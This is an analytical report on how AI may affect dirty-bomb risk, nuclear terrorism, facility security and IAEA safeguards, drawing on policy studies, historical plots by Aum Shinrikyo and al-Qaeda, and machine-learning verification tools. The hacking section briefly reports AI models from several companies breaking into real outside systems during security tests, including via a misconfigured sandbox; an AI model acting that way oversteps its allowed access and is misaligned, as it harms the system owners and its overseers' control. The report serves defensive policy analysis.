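AI is more likely to raise the risk by helping attackers plan. Many terrorist plots fail because the people involved are careless or disorganised, and advice from AI could make them less so. Experts at the 2025 workshops on AI and nuclear security expected AI to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning, not with carrying out the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that some participants doubted how much of this help was new, since software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models existed.

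But AI that helps with planning would be useful for any kind of attack. If it made every plot somewhat more competent, a group would still have the same reasons to prefer ordinary explosives, and might have even less need for exotic weapons. AI could then increase terrorism in general without increasing the share that is radiological. Some people might even lose interest in a dirty bomb after learning from an accurate model how few people it would be likely to kill.

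This argument is weaker for an attacker who has already decided to spread contamination. Better planning would help that person, but the material would still be dangerous and they would still have to obtain it. Capable robots could eventually reduce the danger to people, as they might in reprocessing, but that depends more on machinery than on advice.

### The missing assessments

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of radiological uplift in 2025 or 2026, and several studies of related subjects leave it out. Case Lackner and Kara note in a footnote that AI's effect on security also matters for sites with high-activity radioactive sources, but they limit their work to nuclear material and facilities. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Their section on proliferation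 and terrorism concentrates on whether AI could make uranium enrichment easier, which is irrelevant to a dirty bomb. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions, but the attacks it considers are cyber, biological and chemical.

AI companies have not published findings on whether their models change the risk of dirty bombs. The closest is OpenAI's 2024 judgment that its o1 model, with safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI said its testing was limited because it used no classified information, and models have become much more capable since then.

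Radiological weapons seem to get little attention because people who worry about mass death concentrate on biology, and people who study nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material. That is defensible, since a dirty bomb would probably kill few people. But a small test by government specialists, who could publish only the overall result, would be enough to show whether AI models add to the risk.

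### False alarms and invented attacks

A dirty bomb works largely through fear, so a convincing hoax could do part of the harm without any radioactive material. AI could change the problem most through hoaxes, because they require only information.

There is no well-documented case of an AI-made radiological hoax, but the war with Iran has produced similar fakes. On 3 November 2026 an X user posted a video and claimed it showed an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that day. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) found that the clip was AI-made and had been online for months. The fact-checking site had debunked another claim based on the same clip before the X user posted it.

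A fake can also exaggerate a real event. After a Houthi attack on Riyadh on 18 November, people shared a video that appeared to show a damaged skyscraper. Two online tools flagged it as edited or AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026). The radiological equivalent would be a false claim that an ordinary explosion had released radiation. This would be more believable than an entirely invented attack because people would already have heard the blast or seen the smoke.

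Anyone in Riyadh could look at the tower, but nobody can see or smell radiation, so people would have to rely on somebody with an instrument. Instruments can settle the matter fairly quickly, which is an advantage over many other rumours, but people might not believe the reading. At Goiânia, more than 99 per cent of the people screened were not contaminated. After a successful hoax, frightened people might queue for screening in the same way even though none of them was contaminated.

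AI might also make a rumour harder to rebut, because officials may not see it. Shaw and colleagues describe campaigns that tailor messages to large numbers of individuals, and point out that perhaps only the recipients know the messages exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also mentions realistic false communications that create confusion during a security event, although it is referring to staff at nuclear sites.

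A hoax leaves no contamination to clean up, so most of its harm would end once people accepted that it was false. People have also made bomb threats by telephone for generations, and AI makes such hoaxes more realistic and easier to produce in large numbers. Repeated fakes might make the public more sceptical, but people might then also doubt a genuine warning.

Genuine warnings can spread fear too. Croucher argues that the reports about Iran contained three separate claims (that it was considering an attack, preparing one and able to carry one out), but that most of the public would hear them as a single urgent threat. He proposes that governments state how confident they are when they disclose such intelligence, as analysts must already do in their own reports. This would also help against fakes, because people used to precise official warnings could compare rumours with them.

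### Replacing the sources

The most reliable measure is to have fewer dangerous radioactive sources, because an attacker cannot steal a source that has been removed, however good an AI model's advice is. Guards and border detectors are still necessary for the sources that remain.

The clearest example is the caesium irradiator, which hospitals use to treat donated blood so that the donor's cells do not attack the patient's. X-ray machines can do the same job without radioactive material. In 2008 the United States National Research Council recommended that the government promote safer alternatives to caesium chloride sources, according to IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy*.

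The American replacement programme began in 2014 and is voluntary. The government pays up to half the price of the new machine and removes and disposes of the old one for free, a service the Office of Radiological Security values at $500,000 per device. The University of Connecticut's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*, published in UConn Today, says the programme offset about $882,000 of the cost of replacing a single irradiator from 1969.

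According to the Department of Energy, more than 75 per cent of the country's self-shielded caesium irradiators, machines with shielding built in, are gone or under contract for removal. Some are still in place, so the risk has fallen by less than this figure suggests. The American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026) reports that in April 2026 South Carolina became the 13th state or territory to get rid of its last one. The national goal is to replace all caesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027, but this excludes machines used only for research. The remaining owners may be the least willing to take part, and the government cannot compel them because the scheme is voluntary.

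Replacement does not deal with sources that are no longer in use, such as the one that caused the Goiânia accident. A separate American programme has collected unwanted radioactive devices since 1997, according to the Department of Energy. Regulators also need to check that each source is still at the location listed on its licence, since an inspector who visited the old Goiânia clinic in 1986 could have prevented the accident.

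Preparation can reduce the harm from an attack. By 2023 the United States had given $300 million to high-risk urban areas, including Washington, to buy detectors and train officers. Simple instructions also help. Scribner cites official advice that taking off outer clothing may remove up to 90 per cent of radioactive dust. Governments could also agree in advance on the level of contamination at which they would evacuate or demolish a building. Brazil's officials had to choose their limits during the emergency, and much of the waste they had to store was soil and rubble that would have stayed in place under less restrictive limits.

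## Nuclear terrorism and the security of facilities and materials

Unlike a dirty bomb, an improvised nuclear device needs fissile material, which a group would have to steal or buy. The risk of nuclear terrorism therefore depends mainly on how well the owners of this material guard it. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) counts hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in weapons programmes and civilian use across 22 countries. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) points out that the amount needed for a bomb is small and hard to detect, so the authorities may never recover it once it leaves the facility.

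Some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed worry that AI could help a terrorist group find ways to enrich uranium secretly and on a small scale. But the two groups that tried hardest to get a nuclear bomb were nowhere near running even a small enrichment plant.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a rich Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that only his followers would survive a coming nuclear war. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) reconstructs the cult's nuclear efforts from open sources, some of them unreliable. The cult first tried to buy a weapon in Russia. Asahara met senior officials there in 1992, and the head of Russia's Security Council reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from the cult. Another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, made eight trips to Russia in 1994. His notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead.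 How much?" and a price of $15 million, though nobody knows whether he was recording a real negotiation. Russia's nuclear energy minister refused to meet the cult, and no one sold it a weapon.

Aum also tried to build a nuclear weapon starting from uranium ore. A former member, Naruhito Noda, says in VICE's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the group began talking about building nuclear weapons in 1993 and bought an Australian sheep farm because Japan has hardly any uranium. The cult found little uranium there, and Australia then refused to let key members back in. A rich deposit would not have helped much, because the cult would still have had to enrich the uranium.

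Aum Shinrikyo had recruited more than 300 scientists, but they were mostly biologists, chemists and doctors, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had also predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, which left little time to develop a nuclear weapon. Chemical weapons were easier to make and the cult had got much further with them, so it attacked the Tokyo subway that year with the nerve agent sarin.

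### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda had money and governments willing to shelter it, first in Sudan and then in Afghanistan. In 1993 it was ready to pay $1.5 million for uranium in Khartoum. The member who went to meet the seller later testified in an American court that he did not know whether the deal went through. Other sellers cheated the group with low-grade reactor fuel and "red mercury", a supposed bomb material that does not exist.

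Osama bin Laden consulted Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a veteran of Pakistan's nuclear programme, in Afghanistan. Mahmood reportedly told him that some radioactive material bin Laden claimed to have would not work in a nuclear weapon. After the 2001 invasion, searchers in Kabul found a supposed bomb design that the physicist David Albright judged not credible. Albright (2002) concluded that al-Qaeda had developed only limited abilities, but would probably have acquired nuclear weapons eventually if it had kept its Afghan base.

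Bunn and colleagues describe a more serious effort, drawing on what former American intelligence officials later published. According to those officials, al-Qaeda had a dedicated programme that reported to bin Laden's deputy and had carried out tests with conventional explosives. In 2002 and 2003, after losing Afghanistan, it tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. The two accounts differ on how competent the group was, but in both it failed to obtain the material for a bomb. RAND concludes that such material was probably harder to get than al-Qaeda expected, and that Russian officials were less corrupt than many Western analysts had assumed.

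### Whether a group could succeed

Published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Matthew Bunn of Harvard has argued for two decades that the danger is real. The best-known sceptic, the political scientist John Mueller, has called the likelihood "vanishingly small", according to a rebuttal from the Belfer Center.

Analysts disagree about whether terrorists want nuclear weapons. Mueller, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks they have shown only limited interest. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, accept this for the vast majority of groups but not for al-Qaeda, which obtained a religious ruling in 2003 that permitted the use of a nuclear bomb against American civilians. Later events somewhat support Mueller's view. Islamic State had more money, people and territory than al-Qaeda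 ever did, and it lost that territory without any serious nuclear programme coming to light.

The two sides mostly agree that a government is unlikely to give terrorists a bomb. Mueller quotes Bunn as saying that a ruler who wanted to keep power would be very unlikely to take that risk, since investigators might trace the material to its source.

Mueller disagrees more with Bunn and Wier about how hard theft would be. Mueller argues that guards would resist an armed raid and that pursuit would begin at once. A group that bribed insiders instead would have to rely on several accomplices, any of whom might betray it or sell it something useless. Bunn and Wier reply that thieves have repeatedly taken weapons-usable material without setting off an alarm, as police seizures confirm. They concede that many of these thieves had no buyer and were caught looking for one. That could mean thieves and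 terrorists rarely find each other, or that only the careless thieves have been detected.

Sceptics doubt that a small group could build a nuclear device when Iraq, with all its resources, failed. Bunn and Wier answer that Iraq spent its billions on making the nuclear material, a step that a group with stolen material could skip, and that terrorists could accept a cruder weapon than a state would. They cite a 1977 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which used classified information and found that a small group without access to such information could possibly design and build a crude device. Senator Joe Biden later asked the American weapons laboratories whether this was possible, and they also said yes.

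This answers the comparison with Iraq well. The evidence that a real group could do the work is weaker. Bunn and Wier also rely on the Nth Country Experiment, but its three physicists were unusually able and never built anything. Neither Aum nor al-Qaeda got far enough to test the claim. Bunn and colleagues say only that a crude bomb is potentially within reach of a "technically sophisticated" group that has the material. The record is consistent with that, though it suggests such groups are rare.

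Mueller's most general argument is that a group would have to clear many hurdles in sequence. If there were ten, and a group had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. But this assumes that all groups are equally able. If instead one group in ten cleared each hurdle nine times out of ten, and the others did so about 46 per cent of the time, the average at each hurdle would still be one half, but a group picked at random would have about a one in 28 chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the chance of success depends so much on whether an exceptionally competent group exists.

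The two sides also draw different lessons for policy. Mueller blames exaggerated fears of proliferation for the 2003 Iraq war, which killed well over 100,000 people. Bunn and colleagues point to an estimate that a bomb in Manhattan could kill half a million. Mowatt-Larssen, in *Proliferation and Terrorism*, takes a middle position, arguing that the odds are against the terrorists but the consequences justify denying them any chance. Both fears are reasons to guard the material well, which costs far less than a war. A low estimate of the probability does not justify relaxing security, since the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) also rates the probability as low but attributes this partly to the security programmes themselves.

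### Which obstacles AI could lower

AI would have done little about Aum Shinrikyo's biggest problem, which was that no one in Russia would sell it a nuclear weapon. It might have helped make up for the cult's lack of nuclear physicists, at least in theory. The cult could have learned from a model that mining uranium is only the first step toward a weapon, which might have discouraged it sooner.

Al-Qaeda would have benefited from a current language model, which can explain that red mercury is a hoax. Islamic State also reportedly spent more than a year looking for it. Better advice would save such buyers money and time, and the confusion that has protected the public may not last. But a buyer who can recognize a false offer would still need to find a genuine one.

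AI could also reduce the number of specialists a group needs, leaving fewer people who might reveal the plot. This only slightly weakens Mueller's point about accomplices, because he mostly has in mind corrupt insiders and middlemen, whom software cannot replace in getting material out of a guarded building.

If a terrorist group had to clear ten hurdles, with an even chance at each, its overall chance of success would be about one in 1,000. If AI raised the chance of clearing three of them to three quarters, the overall chance would roughly triple, to about one in 300. But if the group had no chance of getting the material it needed, its overall chance would be zero with or without AI. The most worrying use of AI would therefore be one that weakened security at the sites that hold the material.

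### Insiders and the people around them

At least one insider took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are public, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). An insider has permission to enter, knows the weak points and can wait for an opportunity. In 1992 a worker at a nuclear fuel plant stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a series of thefts so small that nobody noticed. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 power reactor in Belgium. No radioactive material escaped, but the damage was expensive. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two people who had worked in vital areas of the plant had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria.

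An outsider can also look for an insider to use. In 2000 Japanese police found that Aum, which by then ran software companies, had compiled files on 75 people who worked with radioactive materials or on related research. In 2015 Belgian police found hours of video that people linked to the Paris attacks had secretly taken at the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre. Nobody has established why, but they may have planned to kidnap the official or a relative to get into the centre, which held a substantial amount of HEU.

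Both groups had to spend many hours gathering this information. AI can compile personal details about a large workforce quickly, which is one of the main warnings from Shaw and colleagues. Their study describes how an adversary could use the "digital exhaust" left by phones, apps and online accounts to harass, deceive or blackmail staff. Security vetting is meant to identify people who are already disloyal or vulnerable, so it works less well if an adversary can search the whole staff for weaknesses and exploit them.

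The warning is plausible, but the study collects opinions and mostly concerns nuclear forces, not civil sites. Its most striking evidence is that a computer could predict people better than their spouses could after observing as few as 500 social media actions. The research behind that figure measured judgements of personality, such as whether someone is anxious or outgoing. It did not show that a computer could identify people who would help to steal uranium.

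One interviewee, the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, suggested planting profiles of imaginary employees, so that an approach to one would give early warning of a campaign. Shaw and colleagues also want Congress to set up a commission on innovation in nuclear security and to draw in more private companies. An older remedy is the two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone in a sensitive area. Belgium extended it after the Doel sabotage. The rule makes blackmailing a single employee less useful, and it does not require anyone to predict who will turn disloyal.

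### Hacking and separated control systems

Hackers have got into computers at several nuclear organisations. NTI says a 2019 attack on the Kudankulam power station in India targeted "mission-critical" systems. The Indian operator said at the time that the infected computer was on an administrative network, separate from the plant's controls. In 2022 the United States unsealed charges against four Russian officials accused of hacking the company that runs the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The National Academies report that no sabotage resulted.

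In those years a serious intrusion took a skilled team, often one working for a government. That changed in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, 2026). By September Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

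AI models can now do some of the hacking that once required skilled people. Strong states already had such people, so they gain mainly speed and scale. A smaller group could gain an ability it never had if it got hold of a capable model without effective safeguards. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but a nuclear operator may be slow to fix them because it has to show that the change will not affect safety.

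Breaking into a plant's office network is very different from controlling its reactor. Operators commonly keep control and safety systems separate from the internet and office computers, sometimes with equipment that lets data flow out but not in. With this separation, an intruder who reads staff email may learn a great deal but cannot send the reactor a command. Many older plants also have safety equipment that runs on fixed wiring, with no software to attack.

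Stealing material by computer is even harder. Someone has to go to where it is stored, take it and carry it past locked doors, guards and radiation detectors. Hacking might interfere with cameras or records, so a site should also have protections that hacking can't affect, such as heavy doors and guards who check the seals by hand.

Separation from the internet can fail by mistake, however. In Anthropic's own tests, the company told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A nuclear operator can also wrongly believe that its network is isolated, so somebody has to keep checking. Some new reactor designs will make this harder, because their developers plan to rely more on digital systems and remote operation.

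### Drones and faked instructions

The National Academies cite a count of more than 80 attacks on nuclear facilities since 1963, most by malicious actors rather than protesters. Designers planned most older defences to stop people on the ground, but drones can fly over fences. NTI lists drone incidents at nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. It worries that drones could damage a site, watch it or distract its guards, and that AI could coordinate many drones at once.

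A drone attack could disrupt a power station, but it is not a practical way to obtain fissile material, which is kept inside strong buildings. The incidents in Ukraine are also part of a war between states, and a private guard force cannot defend a plant against an army, however good its equipment.

Synthetic voices and documents could trick staff into breaking security procedures. A guard might hear a fake of the site director's voice ordering a gate open, or a clerk might receive convincing papers for a shipment. Shaw and colleagues raise the danger of faked audio and video of trusted people, though they are mainly thinking of national leaders in a crisis. Staff can limit the harm by confirming unusual orders through a second channel that they choose themselves, and sites can require two people to approve any movement of material. These checks may fail if managers expect instant obedience,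 because a guard who fears a reprimand is less likely to confirm an order. NTI wants international guidance to mention encrypted communications and the effect of false information on emergency response.

### AI on the defending side

NTI considers AI promising for spotting anomalies and monitoring insider threats, but gives no measured results. AI is likely to perform much better at some tasks than at others.

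Video analysis is one of the easier uses of AI in nuclear site security. Software can monitor hundreds of cameras without fatigue, and a site can test it by sending staff to climb the fence at night, in rain and in fog. The site can then count how many intruders the software misses and how many false alarms are set off by animals such as foxes.

A model for detecting disloyal employees has very little to learn from, because nobody can stage genuine disloyalty and real cases are few. In the sabotage at Doel, nobody knows whose behaviour the software should have flagged. False alarms are the other difficulty. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of a site's 2,000 employees each month, it will produce 2,400 false alarms over ten years, perhaps for a single real saboteur. Each one puts an innocent person under suspicion, and staff who resent the system may stop reporting their own concerns.

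Software that monitors materials and doors may therefore be more useful than software that assesses people. A series of small losses like those in 1992 could stand out in the accounts even if no single loss did. Staff would respond to such an alarm by recounting the material rather than accusing someone.

Some security failures stem from poor management. In 2017 a guard at the Nevada National Security Site reported sexual harassment, an assault during training and retaliation for complaining. NTI uses the case to argue that guards cannot protect a site if they cannot trust each other. Monitoring software might have flagged the victim, whose behaviour could well have changed, and missed the people responsible.

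### Revising the IAEA's recommendations

Each government decides how to protect its own nuclear sites, but most look to recommendations from the IAEA. The agency first published them in 1972 (Lackner, *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, 2025). The current version, which the agency is now revising, came out in 2011, before modern language models and cheap, capable drones.

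NTI wants the new version to recommend a formal insider-threat programme in every country or at every facility. It also wants computer security covered throughout the text, because a separate chapter might make it look optional. For the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, NTI proposes that governments review threats continuously, pass what they learn to operators and check that operators respond.

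NTI is right to leave technical detail to lower-level guides that the IAEA can update faster, and this last proposal matters most for AI. A site that planned its defences around the hackers of 2024 would have had no reason to expect what AI models could do by the autumn of 2026. The IAEA's recommendations cannot keep up with such rapid change, since more than a decade has passed between some revisions.

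Better-written rules will not help much if governments do not let anyone check how they apply them. The IAEA offers expert reviews of a country's nuclear security on request and has carried out more than 100 since 1996. Only a third of the countries with nuclear materials or facilities have asked for one in the past five years.

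## Machine learning in IAEA safeguards

Safeguards exist in case a government diverts its own nuclear material or hides some of its activities, whereas guards and locks protect the material from thieves.

Checking declared material is largely bookkeeping. Plant operators record what they hold, what comes in and what goes out. The state reports the totals, and inspectors compare these records with what they find on site. They can count fuel assemblies, but at an enrichment or reprocessing plant they have to measure gases, liquids or powders, and no measurement is exact. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves through storage areas. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the samples to laboratories, where traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal work the state never reported.

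### The reform after 1991

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and similar doubts about North Korea soon afterwards, an IAEA working group separated the remedies the agency could use at once under its existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and relevant trade, and lets inspectors visit more places.

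By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 states with a protocol, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. Software cannot extend the IAEA's legal rights of access or reopen Iran's bombed sites to inspectors.

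The agency decides how much to inspect by working out how each state could acquire material for a weapon, for example by diverting declared material or building a secret plant. It sorts these paths into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. It checks short paths and those involving the most sensitive material most often. To help the agency estimate these times, experts from member states helped it define a model secret plant, with the equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run it. If AI supplied some of that knowledge, as Allison and Herzog expect, the agency might have to shorten its estimates for some states and inspect them more.

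In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to figures it presented at its safeguards symposium in November 2026 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, describes its working environment as more financially strained than ever (Madden, *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, 2026). The agency is therefore interested in AI mainly as a way to save inspectors' time.

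### From camera footage to an inspector's decision

Reviewing surveillance video takes up a lot of inspectors' time. At some facilities, inspectors spend several person-days on one month of footage, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. The older software helps by detecting motion, but it also flags workers walking past and other harmless changes.

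Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, describe the IAEA's alternative. It looks for casks, the heavy shielded containers that carry used fuel from a reactor's storage pond to dry storage. A review with a system of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors specify the objects or movements that matter at a facility.
2. People label past images to show which ones contain them.
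3. Developers train a neural network on some of the labelled images and test it on others.
4. New footage arrives from the cameras, and the network searches it automatically on dedicated servers.
5. The review software marks the events that the network found and can fill in part of a report.
6. An inspector watches the marked events, decides what happened and checks whether it matches the state's declarations.

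*Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of a neural network on 475 surveillance images. The network found casks with a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This score combines how many of the casks the network found with how many of its detections were correct, so it does not mean that the network missed 7.1 per cent of casks. The score also applies to single images, whereas a cask moving slowly through a room appears in many, and the network may need to recognise it in only a few of them. But if a crane blocks the view, the network could miss the cask in every image.

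Thomas and colleagues reported that by 2024 the agency's system was far more accurate in tests than motion detection. This is encouraging, but motion detection is a low standard because it cannot tell a cask from a person.

The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool being introduced by inspectors from Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear sites in the European Union alongside the IAEA. In one example, the tool cut the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11. If each event took a minute to check, the work would fall from nearly 12 hours to 11 minutes.

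The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says the tool still catches everything that matters. The example is too small to establish that. Even if all 11 events mattered and the tool caught every one, a tool that misses 24 per cent of such events would do as well about one time in 20. The developers have also run a validation campaign at the inspectorates, which is better evidence than a single example. But a 98 per cent cut in events measures how much work the tool saves, not how often it misses something.

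### Accounting and process data

Accounting offers another use for machine learning. For any period, inspectors can calculate how much material a plant cannot account for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 500, ships 480 and measures 1,017 at the end, leaving a gap of 3 kilograms. That gap is unremarkable if the measurements are typically off by 4 kilograms in total, but it needs an explanation if they are typically off by only half a kilogram. The precise instruments that would reduce the error are expensive, so researchers have long hoped to also use other plant data, such as temperatures, pressures and tank levels. These readings can be more precise, although they do not measure nuclear material directly.

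Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, tested this idea at Sandia with a computer simulation of an enrichment plant. They trained a model to recognise one pattern of lost material, then tried it on that pattern and two others. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more losses and raising fewer false alarms. In one case, the model scored 0.99 on the pattern it was trained on and almost 0 on the other two.

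They then trained models on artificial losses scattered through the simulated plant, many of them unrealistic. The version that performed most evenly scored between about 0.4 and 0.6 on the three original patterns, none of which it had seen. It was much more flexible but still far too unreliable to use alone. Another approach is to train a model only on normal operation and have it flag anything unusual. Earlier studies found that this generally did worse than ordinary accounting, because measurement errors also look unusual.

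These results suggest that progress with video will not carry over easily to process data. A cask looks much the same whether or not its movement is legal, so a network can learn to recognise casks from thousands of legal movements. A model that searches process data for missing material has to recognise the loss itself, and there are almost no real examples to train it on.

### Tools in use and tools on trial

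The IAEA already uses AI to help review surveillance footage and to find and prioritise open-source information, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the agency's report on a workshop it held that January. Euratom's video tool is being deployed.

Other tools are still prototypes or experiments. *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at snl* (Evans, 2024) describes INSPECTA, a digital assistant that Sandia has built and demonstrated on tasks such as checking seals. It can read printed characters and recognise speech on the device itself. Saving one minute on each of the 24,000 seals to be verified in a year would free 400 hours.

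*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets reviewers search surveillance images by typing a description of what they want to find. In a demonstration at a training exercise, it processed the images overnight. If it works as well on real footage, inspectors could look for an object without first labelling hundreds of pictures of it. The audience liked the text search, but their approval doesn't show how many objects it missed.

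AI can also help to verify used fuel by interpreting its gamma radiation or the faint blue light it gives off under water. According to Sokolov's 2021 *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, AI was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to work autonomously. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a tool still needs testing on real fuel before inspectors can rely on it. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for the 2026 symposium lists, under innovation and resilience, both the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools after deployment.

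### How many alarms would be true

Diversions, like the harmful conversations Anthropic's classifier looks for, are probably so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose the IAEA's cameras record 2 million events a year, roughly what 1,400 cameras would produce at 700 events each every six months, and 20 of these events are undeclared cask movements that are part of a diversion. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of the events it looks for and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. All these numbers are assumptions, and most years may have no diversions.

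The result depends heavily on whether the classifier detects diversions directly or detects only casks. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which 20,000 of the events are cask movements, including the 20 undeclared ones.

| | Looking for diversions | Looking for casks |
|---|---|---|
| Events it should find | 20 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags (95%) | 19 | 19,000 |
| False flags (1% of the rest) | about 20,000 | 19,800 |
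| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.1% | about 49% |

Only about one in 1,050 of the diversion detector's alarms would be real, but the detector would still save a great deal of work. At ten minutes per check, it would take about two people a year to check its 20,000 alarms, compared with about 200 people to check all 2 million events.

The cask detector is a better design. Inspectors could quickly dismiss flags with no cask in the picture and compare the rest with the state's declarations. If the declarations accurately cover all lawful movements, 19 movements remain unexplained. The software only has to recognise an object, and inspectors can use the declarations to identify movements that should not have happened. However, such a detector finds only what it was trained to find, so inspectors need other checks for everything else.

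Combining different kinds of evidence also reduces false alarms. Suppose a seal or accounting problem accompanies 90 per cent of real diversions but only 1 per cent of the diversion detector's false alarms. Requiring both signs would leave about 17 true alarms and 200 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 13 would be real. This works only if the two signs are largely independent. A power cut that disabled both the camera and an electronic seal, for example, would produce both signs without any diversion.

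### Scarce examples, secret data and tampering

Models have few historical examples of cheating to learn from, and governments keep some of the relevant images secret, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). Training on lawful activity avoids much of this difficulty, as with the casks. Developers can also create artificial examples. Sandia's Limbo dataset mixes real and computer-generated images of uranium containers because public pictures of them are rare (*Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*). But a model might learn quirks of the artificial pictures, so developers still need to show that it works on real ones.

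Safeguards footage is confidential, so the inspectorates cannot send it to an outside company for labelling, as Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues point out in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (2023). Their approach lets inspectors train the models themselves with as few labels as possible.

The tool that Euratom is now introducing follows this approach. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) describes adding a small classifier for each camera and area of interest to a general vision model. The software uses active learning to select the images whose labels would improve it most, and it applies an inspector's label to similar images. The approach keeps the data in-house and suits facilities that look very different from one another. But if the IAEA did the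 same for all its cameras, it would have at least 1,400 classifiers to test and maintain, and might have to retrain one whenever a plant rearranged a room.

AI also makes it easier to forge evidence. Parada and colleagues worry that states might fake satellite images to hide their own activities or incriminate a rival. Forgery is a greater danger for information from outside sources than for footage from the agency's own cameras, which it can protect with seals and digital signatures. The models need protection too, because anyone who could alter the training labels could change what the software flags.

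### Accusing a state

When the IAEA finds a significant inconsistency, it normally first asks the state for clarification. It may then request more information or repeat its measurements, sometimes while the operator stops a production line for a recount. It can also ask for wider access than usual, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). A serious dispute can go to the agency's board and then to the Security Council, as Iran's did.

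A government accused on the basis of a neural network's output will want to know the evidence, but it may be impossible to explain that output in a way that anyone can check. *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, by Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, describes traditional methods as labour-intensive but proven and interpretable, and says data-driven methods can perform better but are difficult for operators to interpret.

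The objection is weak for video, because the network only flags a few minutes of footage for an inspector to review. If the footage shows a cask leaving the pond, the agency can cite the recording, its date and the lack of a declaration, without relying on the network's output.

Process data is harder to explain to diplomats, because a model's high score based on pressures and temperatures gives them nothing to look at. Shoman and Honnold estimated how much each reading contributed to a model's decision. This can help an engineer find a faulty sensor or a model that relies on irrelevant readings, but it does not establish that material is missing. The IAEA would do better to treat the score as a reason to measure again and base any accusation on the new measurements.

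A state could object that machine-learning software had singled it out for extra inspections. The IAEA could respond by publishing the software's error rates for different types of facility and by carrying out some extra inspections at randomly chosen sites. Showing the state the model would be riskier, because the state's engineers could study what it fails to detect.

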